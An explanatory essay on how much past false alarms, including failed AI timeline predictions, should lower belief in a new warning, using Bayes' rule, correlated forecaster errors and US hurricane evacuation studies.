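# How much failed AI predictions and other false alarms should lower belief in the next warning

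## What a false alarm is and what it can be evidence of

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen at the stated place or time. Tornado sirens, hospital monitors, smoke detectors and human forecasters all produce them. Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have predicted dates by which a machine would match a human being, and many of those dates have passed without such a machine. Probability theory can help determine how far a record like that should lower belief in the next warning. Psychology also matters, because people who have heard several false alarms may stop responding regardless of what they believe.

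The newest predicted date comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. They all expect that 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather keep them and fire every human than keep the best human team without AI. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much.

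Many people answer warnings about AI by pointing to predictions that failed. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the fear of AI to a century of forecasts of ruinous wars that never came. An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists AI predictions that missed their dates.

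These replies leave open the size of the discount, the amount by which earlier false alarms should lower a listener's credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) in the newly announced event. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. He had none of the measurements that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate, so his failure may not count against their forecast. But it may still be relevant, because people who predict dates for their own field may share an optimism that changing methods doesn't remove.

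### Four outcomes and two ways to count failures

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) sorts the outcomes of any warning system into four types. A warning followed by the event is a hit, and a warning without the event is a false alarm. An event without a warning is a miss. When there is neither a warning nor an event, weather services call the outcome an "all clear".

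Here is an invented village with a lookout who watches for wolves on 1,000 nights:

| | Wolf comes | No wolf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout cries | 18 hits | 49 false alarms | 67 |
| Lookout is silent | 2 misses | 931 correct silences | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, which for the lookout is 49 of 67, or 73%. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful nights on which he gives a warning, which is 49 of 980, or 5%. The same lookout can look very bad or very good depending on which figure is quoted.

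Specialists also confuse the two terms. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction by researchers who had written "rate" for "ratio" in an earlier article, surveyed 26 papers in American meteorological journals and found that 10 used the terms inconsistently. The vocabulary came from signal detection, the study of how to tell a signal from noise. Glahn (2004) credits Ian Mason with bringing its central tool, a curve that plots hits against false alarms, to meteorology in 1980.

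Whether a warning counts as false depends on how precisely it specifies a place and time. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force, even if one touches down just outside it. Trainor and colleagues report that, by this standard, 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. That is almost the same ratio as the invented lookout's, and we can't tell from it alone whether the forecasters are any good.

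The same gap weakens any argument from a list of failed AI dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only false alarms. It leaves out progress that came with no warning or with one far too weak, and nobody keeps a register of the years in which sensible people rightly announced nothing. Some of the missing entries would be errors in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress than occurred, which is an error in the direction of a miss. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

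### From a warning to a credence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use in odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In the village, a wolf comes on 20 nights and stays away on 980, so the odds of a wolf before the lookout cries are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The base rate, or probability of a wolf before any warning, is 2%. The lookout cries on 90% of wolf nights and 5% of quiet nights, so the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the initial odds by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49 after a cry, which is a probability of 18/67, or about 27%. The top row of the table shows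 the same 18 and 49.

Textbooks more often write Bayes' rule as a fraction. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), a laboratory study of what people will pay for an alarm, gives belief in the event after a signal as πP₁ / (πP₁ + (1 − π)P₀). Here π is the base rate, P₁ is the probability of the signal if the event is coming, and P₀ is its probability if the event is not coming. Dividing this expression by the matching one for no event cancels the denominator and leaves the odds form.

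A cry from this lookout multiplies the odds of a wolf by 18 but is still usually wrong, because wolves are rare. In a valley where wolves come on 200 nights in 1,000, the same lookout, with the same skill, would have 180 hits and 40 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 18%. His hit rate and false alarm rate describe how well he tells wolf nights from quiet ones. His false alarm ratio also depends on how often wolves come, so it is a poor basis for judging him.

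### What the failure is about

A failed warning may be evidence about the predicted event, the person who gave the warning, or the method that person used. People who argue from false alarms often switch from one of these to another without saying so.

If no wolf comes on Tuesday, there are still about as many wolves in the hills as before. Similarly, a missed AI date rules out arrival by that date, but whether it also makes a later arrival less likely depends on what else the listener thought possible. When 1985 passed without the machine, someone who had been sure it would come by then or never should have moved a long way towards never, while someone who thought any year in two centuries about equally likely should have moved very little. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the reigning champion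 in a match, but not until 1997.

Many warnings also never claimed that the event was likely. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online retelling of the fable, the boy warns only of a 5% chance, but the villagers treat this as a promise that a wolf will come and stop believing him when none does. If his figure is right and the nights are independent, two such warnings in a row will both be false alarms about 90% of the time, so the villagers learn almost nothing about his reliability from them. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, Mackie compares this kind of warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake to buy just because the house didn't burn down.

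This defence could excuse a person for any number of false alarms. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the same fable, acknowledges this and proposes that people keep long records of forecasts and score them. If 100 independent warnings each had a 5% chance of coming true, there would be less than a 1% chance that none did, so a record of 100 such failures would mean the 5% estimate was probably too high. One reader's reply to the essay points out that a warning people heed may prevent the event and then be recorded as false.

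Evidence about the person making the prediction is easier to find. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, notes that in April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and that in August 2026 he forecast superhuman AI in everything digital by the end of 2027. He has moved a similar prediction back two years, and a listener can fairly trust the second one less because the first failed.

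By Bayes' rule, the boy's false alarms should count against him less than most people would guess. Suppose the villagers cannot tell whether he is the careful lookout from the table or a faker who cries just as often without looking. The faker's cries coincide with a wolf only by luck, so 98% of them are false, compared with 73% of the careful lookout's. A false alarm is therefore only 0.98/0.73, or 1.34, times as probable from the faker. Three in a row multiply the odds that the boy is a faker by 1.34³, or about 2.4.

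Villagers who began at even odds would now be about 71% sure that their lookout is a faker. The chance of a wolf at the next cry is 27% if he is careful and 2% if he is a faker. Weighted by how likely the villagers think each type is, their credence in a wolf falls from 14% to 9%. This discount of five percentage points is modest because a careful lookout also raises plenty of false alarms.

Once the villagers are certain that the boy never looks, his cry has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves their estimate of the chance of a wolf at the base rate of 2%. More false alarms can't lower it further, unless he is somehow less likely to cry when a wolf is there. A listener who concludes from a forecaster's bad record that the event will not happen is treating an uninformative forecast as evidence against the event.

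The method matters most when the new warning comes from somebody else. The boy's false alarms are evidence against his sister's warning only if both relied on the same half-blind dog. Likewise, Simon's failed 1965 prediction is evidence against a 2026 forecast only if the two have a shared flaw, meaning a cause of error common to several forecasters. Ball's argument depends on such a flaw, and the natural candidate is that people inside an industry overrate it. Mueller's argument requires a much broader one, since the statesmen and historians who predicted that the next war would end civilisation shared neither a profession nor a technique with today's AI forecasters.

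### Why a good alarm is often wrong

The careful lookout could reduce his false alarms by raising the alarm only when he sees teeth, but he would then miss more wolves. Most alarms involve this tradeoff because they turn a continuous reading into a yes or a no, and somebody has to set the threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out how probable an event must be to justify acting on a warning. Suppose that acting costs C and prevents the whole loss L that the event would cause if people were unprepared. If the event has probability p, acting costs C whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

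Roulston and Smith price six villagers running up a hill for an hour at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Warnings issued just above that threshold will be false about nine times in ten, even if his probabilities are exactly right. The overall false alarm ratio (which Roulston and Smith, like many others, call a rate) will be lower, because on some nights the boy is nearly sure. If his probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the ratio is 45%. For rare dangers, most of the probabilities are low, and the ratio rises towards 90%.

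The worse the disaster, the more false alarms are worth accepting. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, up to 99 wasted trips per wolf are worth making, according to *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, makes the same case for deliberately forecasting fog at airports too often. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the logic to the body, where vomiting, pain and anxiety often occur without a real threat because each does little harm compared with the poison or predator it guards against. He adds that better information, in the form of a wider gap between the readings for danger and safety, reduces the number of false alarms needed for a given level of protection.

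### What the villagers should believe and whether they will come

Aesop's story of the boy who cried wolf conflates how strongly the villagers should believe there is a wolf when he cries again with whether they will respond. Forecasters use the term "cry-wolf effect" for a fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms, whether or not there is a good reason for it.

In the fable, the last warning is true and the flock is lost. That outcome alone doesn't prove that the villagers reasoned badly. Roulston and Smith suspect that they did, because people with a C/L of 0.1 should tolerate far more than two false alarms in three. But this assumes that the boy reports his probabilities honestly, and Aesop's boy was lying. On the invented figures above, two false alarms leave the villagers' credence at 11%, so they should still go. A third lowers it to 9%, just under the threshold, so staying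 in bed is then the right decision, even on the night the wolf comes.

People can also stop responding to alarms without changing their beliefs about the danger. Before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers, someone had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning. People tired of the noise could have done this while still believing that gas was dangerous. Ugarov and colleagues, who cite the case, think switching off the alarm may have raised the death toll.

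A warning service that expects false alarms to reduce the response to later warnings has a reason to warn less often than the C/L rule recommends. Roulston and Smith model this by letting turnout rise with the warning threshold: if the boy cries wolf only when the probability is at least 30%, 30% of the villagers come, and if he waits for 60%, 60% do. With evenly spread probabilities and a very small C/L, expected cost is lowest if he cries wolf only above 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look far too high if false alarms didn't reduce the response. The link between threshold and turnout is a guess chosen to make the algebra easy, and Roulston and Smith say the real relation is poorly understood. The drawback of the higher threshold is that the boy stays silent about a wolf he thinks is 50% likely, because warning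 at that level would lead more villagers to ignore him.

Publishing the probability avoids this, provided that people can use it. Another reply to *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* gives the example of a shepherd whose loss from a wolf would be a hundred times the burden of a warning, and neighbours whose loss would be only ten times the burden of answering it. A bare cry of "wolf" can't suit both the shepherd and the neighbours. If the boy says the chance is 4%, the shepherd can get up and the neighbours can go back to sleep, and none of them has reason to call him a liar if no wolf comes.

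## How to calculate the discount when forecasters differ

The villagers could judge the boy who cried wolf by his own false alarms, but someone who hears a warning from a stranger has only other people's false alarms as evidence, and has to decide how much they should count against the stranger. The calculation uses Bayes' rule and takes five steps. All the numbers in the worked example are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

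Suppose nine forecasters each predicted an event by some date, and all nine dates passed without it. A tenth forecaster now issues a similar warning. Call a forecaster sound if her probabilities are right, so that events she calls 90% likely happen nine times in ten. An unsound forecaster's probabilities are unrelated to what happens, and the events she predicts occur at the base rate of 10%. The listener doesn't know which kind he is hearing.

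Under the Bayesian approach, the listener treats an expert's statement as data to interpret, much like a thermometer reading, and may give it more or less weight than the expert would. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first theory of how to use experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability.

### One forecaster and one false alarm

Start with a forecaster who has a record of her own. She gave the event a probability p, the base rate was b, and the event didn't happen. If she is sound, the chance of that was 1 − p. If she is unsound, it was 1 − b. The false alarm therefore multiplies the odds that she is sound by

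(1 − p) / (1 − b)

If the base rate is 10% and a forecaster's 90% warning fails, the odds that she is sound are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A listener who began at even odds now gives her a 10% chance of being sound. If she had said 20%, the multiplier would be 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and he would still be at 47%. About 19 failed warnings at 20% reduce his trust in her as much as one failed warning at 90%.

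Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* applies this reasoning to a pundit who warns at every American election that a Republican victory will bring dictatorship. A listener who put the risk at 0.00001% per term hears her put it at 90%. He thinks they are equally likely to be right, so he raises his estimate to about 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, his estimate should fall to 0.09%. But if she had said 2% and a less worried friend had said 0.0001%, the same three terms would only move the odds that she is right, rather than the friend, from even to roughly 49 to 51.

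A list of missed dates usually leaves out the most important number here, p, the probability each forecaster gave their prediction. "By 1985" might have meant near certainty, or a best guess that could be off by decades in either direction. A listener who assumes 90% for every prediction will discount the next warning far too much if most of the forecasters would have said 40%.

### Nine failures from one population

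The tenth forecaster has no record, so the listener looks at the population she comes from. Assume for now that he has satisfied himself that all nine earlier forecasters were unsound. He doesn't know what share of the population is sound, and before seeing any of them he thought every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n unsound forecasters and no sound ones, the probability that the next is sound is

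1 / (n + 2)

With n = 9 this is 1/11, or 9%.

The 2 in the formula comes from the prior. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that a prior of this family works like a stock of imaginary past observations. The uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one sound forecaster and one unsound one, so a listener with no record to go on starts at 50%. After one real failure, the proportion of sound forecasters falls to one in three, and after nine it is one in eleven. Early failures lower his trust the most: the first lowers it by 17 percentage points, and the ninth by less than one.

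A listener with more experience should change his estimate less. One of the priors that Babic and colleagues use in their examples is equivalent to having seen ten imaginary successes and ten imaginary failures. A listener with this prior would also start at 50%, but after nine failures he would still give the next forecaster a 34% chance (10/29) of being right. Babic and colleagues call this resistance to change "resilience", and the 50% figure alone doesn't show how much of it a listener has.

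A false alarm doesn't prove that a forecaster was unsound, since sound forecasters have them too. The population calculation can account for this by using the multiplier for a single false alarm. If all nine forecasters had said 90%, the tenth has a 10% chance of being sound, close to the 9% above. If all nine had said 20%, the chance is 41%, because failed warnings of a modest risk only slightly lower the chance that the next forecaster is sound.

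### A forecaster who may be different

The tenth forecaster may not belong with the other nine. Let c be the chance that she comes from the same population. If she does, she is sound with probability 9%. If she doesn't, their record is irrelevant to her and the listener goes back to 50%. With c = 0.5 the probability that she is sound is

0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 30%

The new forecaster belongs in the same population as the earlier ones if she shares a flaw with them, which can happen in many ways. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, pointed out that experts often have similar training, look at the same data and use the same statistical tools. But a similarity counts only if it made the earlier forecasts fail.

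Physics has a clear example. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, measured neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector. A fault in the beam could have misled both teams, while a fault in OPERA's own equipment would leave ICARUS untouched. A physicist who knew only that OPERA had got it wrong would have had to ask how likely it was that the fault lay in the beam, and that probability would have been her c. (The fault was in OPERA's timing equipment.)

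The same approach works for forecasters. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 40% chance that the nine failed because people overrate their own field, which the tenth forecaster probably does too, and a 60% chance that they failed because they lacked measurements that she has. Then c is about 0.4, and the probability that she is sound is 34%. The listener is still guessing, but about causes he can investigate, which he couldn't do if he relied only on the fact that she and the nine are all AI researchers.

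The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built shared flaws into a Bayesian model of testimony in 2003. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, describe it as a network in which each source has its own reliability but one background variable, such as a shared school, influences every source. They then tested whether ordinary people reason this way. Participants heard several sources agree on a claim, then learned that the sources had all attended the same poor school. Participants trusted the sources less, as the model predicts, and also adjusted sensibly when told only that the school might be a poor one. So people can grasp a shared flaw when somebody points it out. But these sources agreed with each other and had no record of failure, so the experiment doesn't show how well people choose c after a run of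 false alarms.

### Old errors that repeat each other

The nine failures may also be worth fewer than nine. If eight of the forecasters copied the ninth, the listener has seen a single mistake nine times. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as the dependent ones:

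effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine failures with r = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8.

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). Suppose n estimates have errors that average zero, and each error has the same variance v, which is its average squared size. If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is v/n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If every pair of errors has a positive correlation r, they cancel less, and the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is k, the number of independent estimates whose average would have this same variance, v/k.

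As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.5, a thousand failures count as slightly less than two. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI models that vote on which of two answers is better, derives a similar ceiling for equally correlated judges. The formula assumes that every pair of forecasters is equally correlated. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that dependent experts are in general worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones, though sometimes we can only put bounds on that number.

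Researchers can measure r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, when the same forecasters answer many questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three AI models from different companies 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5.

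Some of the 0.77 comes from how Spiro measures error, which is the gap between the stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Two careful forecasters who both say 60% will both be off by 0.6 whenever the event doesn't happen, even if 60% was exactly right. This measure therefore can't separate shared bad luck from a shared flaw. Hard questions have a similar effect. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) treats question difficulty as the source of the correlation. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, its method beat methods that assumed independence, which were overconfident.

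Epidemic forecasts show how correlated errors limit the benefit of combining models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the models that teams submitted to the US government's COVID-19 forecasting hub. Combining them cut the error by 34% relative to a benchmark, compared with a theoretical 97% for 28 unbiased models with uncorrelated errors. The 97% looks too high, because averaging 28 independent errors shrinks the typical error by a factor of √28, or 5.3, a reduction of around 80%. Correlation explains much of the gap between 34% and 80%, and bias in the models probably explains some of the rest. In one cluster of 14 models the average correlation was 0.86, so by the formula those 14 count as about 1.15 independent models.

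Experts' opinions can be even more alike than this. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, attribute the correlation between experts largely to correlation among the pieces of information they use. They cite earlier studies that found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between economic forecasts and 0.76 to 0.79 between medical judgements. These figures are not suitable values for r, because they measure correlation between the judgements themselves, and experts also agree when they are all correct.

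With the effective number in the formula for the population, the chance that the next forecaster is sound is 1/(1.8 + 2), or 26%. This is a rule of thumb, because Clemen and Winkler's formula is for averages of numerical estimates, and the listener is counting sound and unsound people. The rule gives the right answer at both extremes. The nine failures count in full when r = 0 and as one failure when r = 1.

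The shortcut is also reasonably accurate for correlations between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all nine forecasters repeated one forecast and a 50% chance that they worked separately, which makes the correlation 0.5. The exact answer for the next forecaster is then 29%, and the shortcut gives 26%.

### From the forecaster to the event

The listener wants to know about the event, and the forecaster's soundness matters only as a means to that. Suppose that a warning from a forecaster he knew to be sound would move him to 60%, while one from a forecaster he knew to be unsound would leave him at the base rate of 10%. If s is the chance that she is sound, his credence in the event should be

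s × 60% + (1 − s) × 10%

The 60% is his own probability after hearing her forecast, and it needn't match the figure she announced. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, a sequel to Morris's paper, the listener multiplies a well-calibrated expert's probabilities by his own and rescales the result, so what he knew beforehand still affects his final probabilities.

The table puts the steps together for nine earlier failures, treating all nine forecasters as unsound.

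| What the listener assumes | c | r | Effective number of failures | Chance she is sound | Credence in the event | Discount (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record at all | – | – | 0 | 50% | 35% | – |
| Same population, independent failures | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9% | 14.5% | 20.5 |
| Perhaps the same population, independent failures | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 30% | 25% | 10 |
| Same population, correlated failures | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 26% | 23% | 12 |
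| Perhaps the same population, correlated failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 38% | 29% | 6 |

The same nine failures can justify a discount anywhere from 6 to 20.5 points. The largest discount requires the forecasters to be similar enough that their record applies to the newcomer, but independent enough that each failure is new evidence. Both could be true if nine people each made their own mistakes in a field where hardly anyone is good at forecasting, but a long list of failures isn't enough to show that.

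Correlation among the old errors reduces the effective sample size, while a flaw shared with the new forecaster makes that sample relevant. People confuse these two effects when they say that the old forecasters "all made the same mistake". If they did, r is high and the nine failures count as little more than one. That doesn't tell us whether the new forecaster makes the same mistake, which is what c describes.

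A listener who has identified the mistake behind the earlier failures doesn't need to count them. If her forecast contains the same mistake, and the mistake is bad enough to make it worthless, his credence should drop to 10%, however many people made the mistake before her. If the mistake explains all nine failures and she has avoided it, those failures are not evidence about her forecast, and his credence should be 35%. The rows in between are for a listener who doesn't know why the earlier forecasts failed.

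The formula for the effective number applies to current warnings as well as past failures. If ten forecasters now issue the same warning and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they too count as only 1.8 independent forecasters. Someone who defends today's forecasters by counting the old failures as one should check whether today's ten forecasts should also be counted as one.

A forecaster whose errors differ from the others' adds more to a combined forecast than her own accuracy suggests. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from five AI models on 113 questions. They scored the results on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out of the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5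 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their predictions were so similar that one could replace the other.

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread around that average, so disagreement between equally good forecasters makes their average more accurate. The study by Aitchison and colleagues covers a single tournament and has no confidence intervals, and they trust the ranking more than the exact scores. Still, it suggests that if a forecaster really does work differently, other people's failures count less against her and her warning adds more to what they have already said.

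### The base rate as a floor

No row of the table goes below 10%, just as no number of false alarms could take the villagers below 2%. Ninety independent failures from the forecaster's own population would lower the listener's credence to about 10.5%. If she had no record, her warning would raise it from 10% to 35%, so the largest possible discount is 25 points. The maximum is smaller for a listener who trusted forecasters less to begin with. If he thinks only one stranger in five is sound, an unknown forecaster's warning raises his credence to only 20%, and the discount can be at most 10 points.

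Bovens and Hartmann's basic model has the same floor. As Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain, a reliable source in this model always reports the truth, and an unreliable one is a randomizer, whose answers have no more to do with the truth than a coin toss. Bovens and Hartmann represent a partly reliable witness as uncertainty about which of the two she is. Let h be the listener's credence in a claim before she reports, ρ the chance that she is reliable, and a the chance that a randomizer would say yes. After she says yes, his credence should be

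h(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / (hρ + (1 − ρ)a)

If h is 10% and ρ and a are both 50%, the answer is 25%. If ρ is 0, the a's cancel and the answer is h, the probability he started with.

This model also implies that when a witness says something improbable, the listener should trust her less even before he learns whether she was right. In the example, the chance that she is reliable falls from 50% to 17% as soon as she says yes, because a truthful witness would rarely say yes, while one who answers at random would say it half the time. The table leaves out this effect because it assumes that sound and unsound forecasters are equally likely to issue the warning. If unsound forecasters are more likely to issue it, the listener should lower s before he looks at anyone's record.

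Astral Codex Ten gives the practical version of the floor. If a pundit says that Fidel Castro is about to die and he doesn't, the listener should go back to the actuarial table, which gives the ordinary chance that a man of Castro's age will die that year. (That ordinary chance also rises with every birthday, which complicates warnings about anything due at an unknown time.)

A listener's credence in an event can fall below its base rate in two ways. One is that the source is what Merdes and colleagues call anti-reliable, like an instrument labelled backwards so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. Such a source is informative, and a listener who knows about the fault should believe the opposite of what it indicates. To treat a forecaster this way, the listener needs reason to think that she is more likely to warn when the event is not coming than when it is. A record of nothing but false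 alarms is not enough reason, because a source that warned of a rare event at random would have much the same record.

Belief can also fall below the base rate when the base rate itself came from the forecasters. Someone who says 10% "before hearing any warning" may have got that number from decades of warnings in newspapers and films. If the people behind those warnings turn out to be unsound, the 10% has to come down too. He should check where the number came from before he treats it as the floor.

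### When the listener can check the evidence

So far the listener has had only the forecaster's word. Merdes and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Collins and others, distinguish between a source who simply asserts a claim and one who passes on evidence for it. A doctor who tells a patient that he has a disease is offering her word as the evidence, but if she tells him that his blood test shows a raised level of some marker, she is passing on evidence that somebody else could assess. Her record as a diagnostician matters a great deal when she gives only the diagnosis, but much less when she gives the test result, where the main worry is whether she has reported it correctly.

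In the worked example, a sound forecaster's warning moves the listener from 10% to 60%. In odds, that is a move from 1:9 to 3:2, a likelihood ratio of 13.5. If the warning's strength comes entirely from evidence that the listener can examine and weigh for himself, he should be at 60% however many of the forecaster's colleagues have failed. Their failures were a reason to doubt her judgement, and he no longer depends on it.

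Usually he can check only part of what her forecast rests on. Suppose it rests on measurements and an extrapolation from them. He checks the measurements, and they alone have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises his probability from 10% to 25%. He still has to take the extrapolation on trust. If she is an unsound forecaster, he stays at 25%, so the floor has risen from 10% to 25%. With no record he would be at 42.5%, and with nine independent failures from her own population he would be at 28%. The discount has therefore shrunk from 20.5 points to about 14.

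Checking the evidence also shows how much of it two forecasters share. Babic and colleagues recommend combining people's evidence instead of averaging their credences. In their example, Ahmed has watched 100 tosses of a coin and seen 30 heads, while Beatrice has watched 10 and seen 3. Each puts the chance of heads at 30%. If they watched different tosses, their combined evidence is 110 tosses. If Beatrice's 10 were among Ahmed's 100, she adds no evidence, but someone who heard only the two estimates would think she had confirmed his. When a listener can see that two forecasters extended the same line on the same chart, the listener doesn't have to guess r for that part of their evidence.

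The record still matters, because a forecaster chooses which evidence to show and the listener may be no better at reading it than she is. Suppose the nine earlier forecasters also published their reasoning, and competent people examined it at the time and found it convincing. Their failures are then evidence that this kind of reasoning persuades people when it shouldn't, and that applies to the listener too. He should discount his own assessment, by an amount that depends on how closely the new evidence resembles the old.

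### The objection that c and r are guesses

The objection that this arithmetic only disguises two guesses is partly right. Measuring a correlation requires forecasts from the same people on many questions, as in Spiro's study. Nine people who each made one failed prediction don't provide that data.

Even with good data, using estimated correlations to weight forecasts has often worked poorly. Clemen's (1989) *Combining forecasts*, a review of more than 200 publications, describes studies of economic forecasts in which such weights did badly and ignoring the correlations was usually better. This is probably because estimating skill and correlation from a short record adds errors of its own, as *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains.

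But those studies were about how much weight to give each forecaster in an average, where equal weights are a sensible default. There is no similar default for deciding how much evidence nine failures provide. A listener who ignores r is in effect setting it to 0, which produces the largest discount the record could justify. Similarly, someone who dismisses the tenth forecaster by citing the earlier failures is assuming that c is close to 1, and someone who replies that this time is different is assuming that it is close to 0. Writing down values for r and c at least lets other people dispute them.

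Some ways of guessing a correlation also work better than others. In experiments reported in *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found that correlations people stated directly varied less than those worked out from their answers to other kinds of question, and that training and experience with the variables helped somewhat. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging guesses from several people, or from several methods, can improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. A listener unsure of r could therefore ask three colleagues and average their guesses.

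He can also check whether the guess affects his decision. In the worked example, if c is between 0.2 and 0.8 and r is between 0 and 0.5, credence in the event is between 19% and 33%. If acting on the warning costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, acting is worthwhile when credence is above 10%, so he should act whatever the values of c and r within those ranges. If it costs a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 25%, and his decision depends on whether the new forecaster shares the old forecasters' flaw.

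## Hurricane and tornado warnings in the United States

Researchers have found little sign of a cry-wolf effect after hurricane false alarms, and their results for tornadoes conflict. We might expect the effect to be stronger for hurricanes, because their false alarms are far more disruptive. A family may have to drive inland and pay for a motel after a hurricane warning, but a tornado warning means spending a short time in the safest part of the house.

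### Two evacuations of the South Carolina coast

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, for Hurricane Bertha in July and for the stronger Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. South Carolina had some wind damage, but for most people on its coast both evacuations were false alarms.

*Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran. Interviewers questioned 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores. Of these, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so more people left after the first false alarm than before it. About three-quarters made the same choice both times.

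Most residents who stayed said the storm seemed unlikely to hit them or not severe enough to matter, or that their homes were safe. When Dow and Cutter asked about the next hurricane, 48% said it would depend, 21% said they would stay, and the rest said they would leave. Of those who planned to stay, only a few blamed the false alarms, with comments such as "Government leaders cried wolf too often", and 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran. So most of them had already chosen to stay before either storm missed them.

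These figures don't rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Fran was the stronger storm. Perhaps 70% would have evacuated for Fran if Bertha had never happened. A better test would compare South Carolinians with people who faced the same two storms but were hit by Bertha.

*Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker 1997) allows that comparison. The US Army Corps of Engineers commissioned the study, and interviewers telephoned 815 residents in January 1997. About half lived in or near Myrtle Beach, and the rest in the part of North Carolina that both storms hit.

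| | Left for Bertha | Left for Fran | Bertha evacuees who left again for Fran |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina (spared both times) | 34% | 49% | 89% |
| North Carolina (struck both times) | 44% | 57% | 91% |

Evacuation rose by 15 percentage points in South Carolina, where the false alarm had occurred, and by 13 in North Carolina. The rise should have been smaller in South Carolina if the false alarm had put people off. South Carolinians who had left home unnecessarily for Bertha were also about as willing to evacuate again as North Carolinians who had fled a real hurricane.

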